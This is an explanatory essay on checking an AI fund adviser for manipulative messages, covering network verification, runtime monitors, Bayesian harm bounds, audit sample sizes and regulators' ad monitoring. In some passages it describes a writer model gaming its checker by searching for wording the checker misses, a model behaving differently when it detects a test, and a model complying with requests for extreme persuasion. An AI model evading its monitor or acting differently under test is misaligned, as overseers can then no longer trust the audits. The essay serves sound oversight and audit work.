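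Proofs about all inputs also cover inputs that would never occur. When the researchers checked a rule about a digit classifier in the ordinary way, the counterexamples were often random noise. They then added a second network to estimate whether an image resembles the training data, and applied the rule only to images that did. The counterexamples then looked like digits. Doing the same for the adviser would exclude gibberish prompts, but an attacker might use a strange prompt because the proof doesn't cover it.

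### Rules taken from examples

A developer who doesn't trust *g* could define acceptable behaviour by examples instead. Most work on verifying networks does this, by taking a labelled picture and proving that the network gives the same answer for every picture that differs from it only slightly.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, argue that such specifications are overfitted because they cover only the area immediately around known examples. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the regions around the training images covered none of the test images. A new picture of a 1 can be further from every known 1 than some doctored image that the network misreads, in which case no region wide enough to include the new picture can be proved safe.

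The problem would probably be worse for text, where it isn't clear what "slightly different" means. Geng and colleagues ask whether two sentences that differ by one synonym should count as the same. Changing one word in the adviser's message, from "could lose your savings" to "will lose your savings", turns a possible danger into a certain one.

Their alternative is to look for a pattern of active and inactive neurons in the network that most examples of a digit share, then prove that the network never misclassifies an image that produces the pattern. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, but stricter patterns cover fewer. The loosest pattern for the digit 0 matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, along with 20 images of other digits. A stricter one matched only one image of another digit, but only 775 zeros.

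A pattern drawn from the network also reflects what the network has learned. If a checker has learned to treat profanity as manipulation, its typical pattern for manipulation may include profanity, and a proof about that pattern wouldn't expose the mistake.

### How large a network can be

The networks in Xie and colleagues' experiments were tiny, with at most 105 hidden neurons, and the researchers shrank pictures of traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the proofs manageable. Their program finished nearly every task on a laptop within half an hour, but on the digits it found only counterexamples and proved no rules. It proved one rule for all the traffic-sign networks, perhaps because the pictures were small.

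Verification tools have improved since then, but language models have billions of parameters. They also write a message one word-piece at a time, usually with some randomness, so a proof about the adviser would have to cover a long series of calculations. A proof about a small checker is more realistic, but it could show only that the checker behaves consistently, for example that it gives the same verdict when somebody adds a space.

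*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) points out that neural network verifiers have bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker could exploit. A large verifier is too complex to verify directly, so researchers have it produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. For Marabou, a popular verifier, they have also proved that the simpler program is correct. This gives us more reason to believe a proof, but it doesn't show that the theorem is the one we wanted.

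Komendantskaya divides a proof about a whole system into three steps. The first proves something about the network's numbers, the second translates that into a statement about the problem the network is solving, and the third shows that the whole system is then safe. In her example, a network controls a car's brakes. The third step uses equations of motion to show that if the network always brakes hard enough at a given distance and speed, the car won't hit the one in front. For the fund adviser, the third step is the difficult one. It would have to show that if *g* flags none of the messages, nobody is manipulating the saver, and we have no comparable equations for how messages affect savers.

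### A filter makes the proof easy

A much easier way for the company to ensure that savers never receive a message that *g* flags is to use *g* as a filter. The proof then covers only a few lines of ordinary code and works for a writer of any size. Verifying the writer itself is worthwhile only if somebody might remove the filter, as they could with a model running on their own computer.

Fred Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. His monitor watches a program run and stops it just before it breaks a rule. He showed that this works only if each run can be judged without comparing it with other runs. A violation must also show up after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

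The truth, bias and argument rules fit this description as long as a checker can judge each message from the conversation so far. A monitor with memory can also enforce rules about a whole conversation, such as "warn the saver about losses no more than twice". This partly addresses El-Sayed and colleagues' worry about persuasion in small steps, because the monitor can count the steps if someone has defined them.

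A monitor can't enforce the rule "tell the saver about the fees at some point", because the adviser might still do it at any time before the conversation ends. The company can fix this by setting a deadline, such as "before the saver confirms the switch". The monitor can then block the confirmation until the adviser has told the saver about the fees.

Other rules can't be judged from one conversation. Michael Clarkson and Schneider named these *hyperproperties* in a 2010 paper of that title. An ordinary property determines whether each run of a program is acceptable, while a hyperproperty determines whether a whole set of runs is.

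| Rule for the adviser | What reveals a violation | Can a monitor of one conversation enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never invent a deadline | One message | Yes, if its checker recognises one |
| Warn about losses at most twice | One conversation so far | Yes, if it keeps count |
| Mention the fees before the saver confirms | One conversation so far | Yes |
| Give the same advice to savers who differ only in their politics | Two conversations | No |
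| Appeal to fear in under 1% of messages | The whole collection | No |

The fourth rule matters for manipulation because an adviser could tailor its claims to each audience while every message looks reasonable. In a similar example from OpenAI, a committed Democrat asks about a court decision. A checker that reads only the answer might notice that it leans one way, but comparing it with the answer to a committed Republican who asked the same question would show whether the model had adjusted it to please the user.

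Clarkson and Schneider describe a class of hyperproperties that can be refuted with a fixed number of runs, and for this rule two runs are enough. Xie and colleagues define fairness in much the same way. If two inputs differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex, the network's outputs must be equal, so a counterexample is always a pair of inputs. Real savers never match this closely, but the company can create the second saver in a pair. Before it sends a message, it can give the writer the same conversation with the saver's politics changed and compare the answers. This doubles the amount of writing, and because models answer with some randomness, a single difference may be due to chance. The company would also need a checker to decide whether two differently worded messages give the same advice.

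An inspector can't prove from any fixed number of messages that the last rule in the table was broken, because enough harmless messages could bring the share of frightening ones back under 1%. The company has to estimate that share from a sample, and the checker's errors make the estimate less reliable.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for combining these techniques is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that an AI system should come with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a probability instead of a certainty,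 and the paper describes weaker and stronger versions of each part.

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about effects, so a specification that protects the saver's ability to decide would need a world model that includes the saver. Output-level influence rules look easier to fit into this plan. If the specification concerns only the text, the world model needs little beyond the text and perhaps some financial records, but the guarantee would not cover effects on the saver.

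Andrew Dickson criticised the whole approach in a forum post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the physical world, so at best they establish something about an approximation of it. He says the threats that worry people most involve things that are too complicated to model well, such as living organisms, and that even a good model needs accurate measurements of the world's present state, which are hard to get. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

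Supporters can accept the first of these points. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is relative to the world model. Engineers also rely on approximate models when they build bridges, and add a safety margin for what the model leaves out. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, has answered similar criticism by saying that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but designers can bound how likely failures are and limit the damage.

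This is a good reply for bridges, and perhaps for power grids or drug doses, where we can measure how far the model is from reality. It is much weaker for persuasion. An engineer can load a beam until it breaks and learn what margin to allow, but there is no comparable test for how much social pressure a saver can take before she stops thinking for herself. Carroll and colleagues' review of attempts to measure manipulation gives little reason to expect one soon. Dickson's objection about complexity therefore seems to hold for effect-based rules, while output-level rules avoid it only by not considering the effect on the saver.

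### A bound for each message

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also study guarantees that allow for uncertainty about which world model is right. They consider a guardrail that estimates, before each action, how likely the action is to cause harm. The guardrail starts with many hypotheses about the world and uses data to update the probability of each.

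Suppose the guardrail has three hypotheses about how savers respond to a warning from the adviser:

| Hypothesis | Probability, given the data | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savers treat the warning as information | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| Some savers panic | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| Most savers panic | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, 3.6%. But only one hypothesis is true, and if it is the second or third, the average is far too low. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic, the one with the largest product. Here that is the second hypothesis, so the guardrail would use 20% as the chance of harm.

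The reasoning behind this is short. Write *h*\* for the true hypothesis, *D* for the data and *x* for the message. The product for *h*\* can't exceed the largest product, so

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,h^*) \;\le\; \frac{\max_h\, P(h\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,h)}{P(h^*\mid D)}$$

If the data come from independent observations of the same process, then with enough of them *h*\* becomes the most probable hypothesis. The pessimistic hypothesis is then at least as pessimistic as the truth, so its 20% is a valid upper limit on the chance of harm. Before that point, the true chance may be higher than 20%. In the example, it is 90% if most savers panic.

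For data that aren't independent, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the probability of *h*\* never falls below δ times its starting value. The guardrail can therefore replace the unknown denominator with δ*P*(*h*\*), if it can put a lower limit on *P*(*h*\*), the starting probability of the truth. This is safe but very cautious. If *h*\* started at 10% and δ is 5%, the denominator is 0.005, and the bound in the example comes to 360%, which is useless. The largest product would have to be under 0.00005 to show that the chance of harm is below 1%.

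Unlike a conformal threshold, this second bound covers every message at once whenever it holds. A company could pick the most persuasive of 100 drafts and the bound for that draft would still be valid. The bound also applies to the specific message the saver reads, rather than to an average over messages.

Those advantages depend on calculating the probabilities exactly, but a developer would have to approximate them with a neural network for hypotheses rich enough to describe people. A writer optimised against that network could then look for messages whose danger it underestimates. The true hypothesis also has to be on the list. The data have to record harm, so somebody must decide which savers the adviser harmed in past conversations. If the guardrail predicts violations of the bias rule instead, it needs labels from people. Where professors and laypeople label the same messages differently,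 there may be no single true hypothesis.

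## What would a rigorous checking pipeline need?

Every guarantee for a learned checker depends on labels from people, who often disagree about what the rules on truth, bias and argument forbid. A company that wants to defend a claim of compliance should therefore rewrite its rule before building a checker.

### A rule that judges apply in the same way

"Do not put pressure on the saver" leaves each judge to decide what pressure is. The company behind the fund adviser could replace it with four narrower requirements:

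1. A fund's return must match the figure that the fund published for the last calendar year, after fees.
2. The adviser may mention what other people have done only if the saver asked, or if the message gives those people's reasons.
3. A warning about losses must be accurate for the funds that the saver holds.
4. A deadline must come with the event that sets it.

Several judges should then separately label the same few hundred messages, many of them borderline, so that the company can calculate how well they agree on each requirement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha measure of agreement, suggested relying on labels only when alpha is at least 0.8. Alpha was about zero for the professors and laypeople who labelled Google DeepMind's borderline messages. If the judges agree too little on a requirement, the company can reword it, add examples or drop it.

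The narrower rule forbids less. "You don't want to be the last to move" arguably satisfies all four requirements, though it affects the saver in much the same way as a remark about people of the same age. The company should publish what it dropped as well as what it kept. Otherwise, readers who see a claim about "our rule on pressure" will assume the rule covers every kind of pressure.

### The record for one message

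For each message, the pipeline should store the checker's interpretation, its evidence and its verdict separately. With only a verdict, nobody could tell whether the checker had misread the sentence, looked up the wrong fund or made a bad comparison. The adviser's message to the saver might leave this record:

| Words in the message | Interpretation | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The index fund returned 8% last year" | Calendar year, after fees | The fund's annual report gives 8.0% | Pass |
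| "yours returned 5%" | Same period, also after fees | The fund's annual report gives 5.0% | Pass |
| "Most people your age have already switched" | Mentions other people and gives no reasons | The saver never asked about other people | Fail |
| "you could lose your savings" | Warns of losing most or all of the money | The saver's holdings, which the checker has no permission to see | Undecided |
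| "switch this week" | Sets a deadline | The message names no event | Fail |

An ordinary program can compare the two returns with the annual reports without making arithmetic mistakes. A learned model still has to find the claims and pick the right funds, but its choices are in the interpretation column, where a person can correct them. The record should also note that none of the four requirements covers whether the word "So" is justified.

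The record also needs the date, the versions of the writer, the checker and the rule, and the number of drafts the adviser wrote. An auditor can use the version numbers to rerun the check. The number of drafts matters because picking the most persuasive of many passing drafts can greatly raise the violation rate.

The message fails on two lines, so the company sends it back to the writer. A version that passes might read: "The index fund returned 8% last year and yours returned 5%, both after fees. Neither figure tells you which will do better this year." Fewer savers would probably switch after reading that. If the writer sees why each draft was rejected, it can look for wording that the checker misses, so the company should limit the number of attempts.

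### Three verdicts and a default

The pipeline needs an "undecided" verdict for cases like the warning about lost savings, where the evidence exists but the checker can't see it. It also needs one for cases where trained judges disagree even with complete evidence. If the company forces these cases into "pass" or "fail", the labels will partly depend on which judge read the message.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) uses a similar scheme. In *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), it applied a rule that nobody who is, or seems to be, under 25 may drink, gamble or play a significant role in alcohol or gambling ads. An age-prediction model flagged ads with people who might be under 30, five years above the limit to allow for the model's mistakes. Experts then rated the ads. Of 4,841 ads that contained faces, 1.7% were clear breaches and 7.8% were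 possible breaches, where some viewers might think a person was under 25.

So between 1.7% and 9.5% of those ads broke the rule, depending on how the doubtful cases are resolved. This range doesn't account for anyone the age model missed. A company should publish both numbers, because if it published only its clear breaches, it could improve its figure by encouraging its judges to choose "undecided" more often.

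The pipeline also needs a rule, set in advance, for undecided messages. Blocking them all can do harm. The saver whose fund depends on a failing property developer could lose his money while an accurate warning waits for review, whereas holding back a sentence about what other people his age have done would do him very little harm. A sensible default might be to send undecided warnings with a note on what the adviser couldn't check, and to block undecided encouragement to buy or switch.

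### How many messages people have to read

In the running example, the adviser writes a million messages a day, of which 0.5% break the rule. The checker has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.95. To measure that specificity to within 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to label this many compliant messages:

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.95\times 0.05}{0.002^2}\approx 45{,}600$$

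The same formula gives the cost of other margins.

| Error rate | Margin, in percentage points | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1 | 1,800 compliant messages |
| Specificity | 0.5 | 7,300 compliant messages |
| Specificity | 0.2 | 45,600 compliant messages |
| Sensitivity | 5 | 87 violations, from about 17,400 random messages |
| Sensitivity | 2 | 542 violations, from about 108,000 random messages |

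Labeling 45,600 messages at one minute each would take one person about 20 weeks of full-time work. At the 12 minutes per text that Helwe and colleagues needed, it would take more than five years. If it is doubtful that experts would agree on the labels, two of them should label every message, which would double the total working time.

Even if the company measured the specificity to within 0.2 points, it could say only that the violation rate is between about 0.28% and 0.72%, because an error of 0.2 points in the specificity moves the Rogan-Gladen estimate by slightly more than that. The audit of random flagged and passed messages described earlier gave a narrower range with only 5,000 labels. The company should therefore spend most of its labelling budget on random audits of its own messages rather than on measuring the checker's specificity very precisely.

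The audit has to include messages that the checker passed, because any violations it missed are among them. The sample of flagged messages shows how many harmless messages the company blocks.

A single audit of the whole service can miss a group for which the checker works badly. Five topics in four languages make 20 groups, and auditing each with 5,000 labels takes 100,000 labels for every new version of the adviser. Measuring specificity in each group to within 0.2 percentage points would take 912,000 labels in total. A smaller company will have to merge some groups and should say which ones.

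### New audits and an outside auditor

An audit's results go out of date when the writer, the checker, the prompt or the rule changes, so any of these changes should trigger a new audit. A sudden change in what savers ask about, such as after a fall in the stock market, should also trigger one.

The flag rate is an easy warning sign to monitor between audits, but it hardly changes when the checker starts to miss more violations. The company therefore also needs audits at fixed intervals, and a held-back checker may catch some problems between them.

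An auditor independent of the developer should draw the samples, choose the labellers and publish every audit, including those with bad results. The auditor needs to see the conversations and know how many drafts, prompts and versions the developer tried. The developer can train the adviser or the checker on the violations the auditor finds, but the auditor then has to draw a new sample.

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Auditing a random sample of messages that the company has already sent also avoids this problem, because the model wrote them in normal use.

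### Who bears the cost of caution

The company pays for the labels, but savers bear most of the cost of delays and wrongly blocked messages.

Suppose, as before, that the checker's specificity is 0.99 on routine messages and 0.75 on messages about losses, and that one compliant message in six is about losses. The published average would be 0.95. Readers couldn't tell from it that the checker would wrongly block one in four good answers to savers worried about losing money, compared with one in 100 for savers with routine questions. Five-sixths of the wrongly blocked messages would be about losses.

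Human review before sending avoids some of these mistakes but adds a delay. If 2% of the adviser's messages were undecided and each took a minute to review, the company would need about 45 full-time reviewers every day. Savers would still wait longest when the market is falling, because alarming messages are most common then.

The company has reasons to block both too little and too much. It loses sales if its checker blocks persuasive messages, which favors a lenient threshold. But regulators and journalists are more likely to notice a manipulative message than a useful answer that was blocked, which favors a strict one. If the company published how many harmless messages it blocked on each topic, outsiders could see whether it had favored leniency or strictness.

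### What AI developers publish

Developers now report tests for manipulation when they release a model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), one of the more detailed reports, mainly examines whether the model could change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. In a study of 610 people, the company found that Gemini 3 Pro influenced them more than flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for concern.

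An automated check also counted manipulative cues. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when their only instruction was to help a simulated user decide. The report gives no rates for these cues. Akbulut and colleagues published rates in a 2026 study, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as the foundation of its manipulation testing.

The report's section on manipulation gives no error rates for the automated check, so a reader can't rule out that the newer model merely writes in a style that the check flags more often. Error rates for each model version would help settle this.

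Outside testers also sent an early version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy. Their own classifier flagged few responses as overtly harmful. The section doesn't name the testers, state the rate or give the classifier's error rates, though it reports that subject experts validated the classifier.

Three months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone, without any trick to get around its safeguards, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never complied on extreme topics. Both results on Gemini could be right, because a model can attempt to persuade in language that a classifier doesn't count as overtly harmful. But readers can compare them only if both groups of testers publish the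 rule they applied.

Newer documents cover similar ground. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation alongside its sections on weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomes the amount of detail but complains that he often had no way to tell what a score meant. He also thinks the company chose its comparisons with older models selectively, most clearly on sycophancy, so that the new model always came out ahead.

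Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* suggests a good test for such documents. An outside reader should be able to trace each safety claim back to a measured behaviour, and forward to the company's precautions and the risk that remains. Where the reader can't do this, they have only "a summary of institutional judgement". A published set of records like the one for the fund message would let the reader trace a claim back to measured behaviour.

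The European Union's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers part of this. It lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Developers who sign it commit to evaluating their models, using independent outside evaluators (with some exceptions), and reporting to the EU's AI Office.

But both the Code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. The Act bans subliminal techniques, for example, only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Code is therefore not a standard for checking messages, and a company could run the whole pipeline and still lack the evidence about effects on people that matters under the Code. This evidence is hard to get because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so Akbulut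 and colleagues measured milder outcomes.

### A regulator's working system

The ASA has more experience than most AI developers of applying written rules to persuasive messages on a large scale. According to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*, its Active Ad Monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million online ads for 36 projects in 2025, up from 28 million ads in 2024. The system collects ads, AI models flag those that may break the advertising code, and experts review the flagged ads. The ASA's public description, *Active Ad Monitoring system*, says that AI can't make the careful judgements that regulation requires, and that people make the decisions.

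All of the regulator's work in 2025, including handling more than 40,000 complaints, led advertisers to change or remove 22,383 ads. The annual report doesn't separate the AI system's contribution from the rest.

The ASA also published error figures for one trial. Its *Pulse Report* (2025) describes how a large language model checked nearly 6,000 ads against every rule in the code's alcohol section. The prompt included the rules, examples from past rulings and principles that the ASA's experts use. The experts reviewed every ad the model flagged and a sample of the rest. They estimated a precision of about 40% and a recall of about 65%, without giving margins of error.

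After this review, the ASA judged 96% of ads for alcoholic drinks very likely compliant, 2% very likely non-compliant and 2% borderline, each plus or minus one percentage point. If the last two groups are the problems the model was meant to catch, 6,000 such ads would include about 240. The model would catch 156 of them, miss 84 and raise 234 false alarms, which implies a specificity of about 96%. This reconstruction is rough because the trial also included ads for alcohol-free drinks, but it suggests that the model's 40% precision depends heavily on how common problem ads are. With a violation rate of 0.5%, like the fund adviser's, the same model would have a precision of about 7%.

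The trial also supports narrowing the rule, because the model did best on the more definite requirements. One mock-up, based on a real ad, describes a drink as "Gentle on the Waistline", which is a forbidden health claim, and the experts agreed with the model's flag. Another has the slogan "the night of your life", with a cartoon animal and flying underwear, and the experts thought it needed further investigation. Many of the borderline ads similarly implied that alcohol brings happiness or social success. About 48% of ads for alcohol-free drinks had a potential problem, but it was nearly always a missing or unclear statement of alcohol content, which is much easier to check.

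The ASA doesn't publish error figures for all its checks. After it ruled against airlines' "sustainable" and "eco-friendly" claims in 2023, a follow-up covered about 140,000 ads, and the ASA reports finding five clear breaches. Its briefing doesn't give the follow-up's recall. If the recall matched the alcohol trial's, the true number of breaches would be about eight, but a filter that missed nearly every breach could also have found only five.

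The ASA usually examines ads after the public has seen them, whereas the fund company can check a message before it goes out. But the ASA is independent of each advertiser whose ads it examines, even though the advertising industry set it up and pays for it. The fund company would need an outside auditor to get similar independence.

### What the company could claim

After one day's audit, the company behind the fund adviser might be able to publish this:

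> On 14 September, version 4 of our adviser wrote one million messages in English. Our checker blocked 54,450 of them and we sent the rest. An independent auditor had two experts read 3,000 of the sent messages, chosen at random. They found none that clearly broke version 3 of our rule on pressure, and could not decide about 60. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the messages we sent that day clearly broke the rule. In a random sample of 2,000 blocked messages, 1,830 obeyed it. We did not measure how the messages affected savers' decisions.

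An outsider with access to the records could check every number in that statement. The 60 undecided messages are 2% of the sample, at least 20 times the limit on clear violations. A critic who counted them all as violations could calculate a much higher figure from the numbers in the statement.

The pipeline could not support the sentence that the company's marketing department would probably prefer:

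> Our adviser never manipulates its users.

"Never" covers messages nobody sampled and versions that don't exist yet. "Manipulates" covers effects on savers that nobody measured and forms of pressure that the company removed from the rule so its judges could agree.
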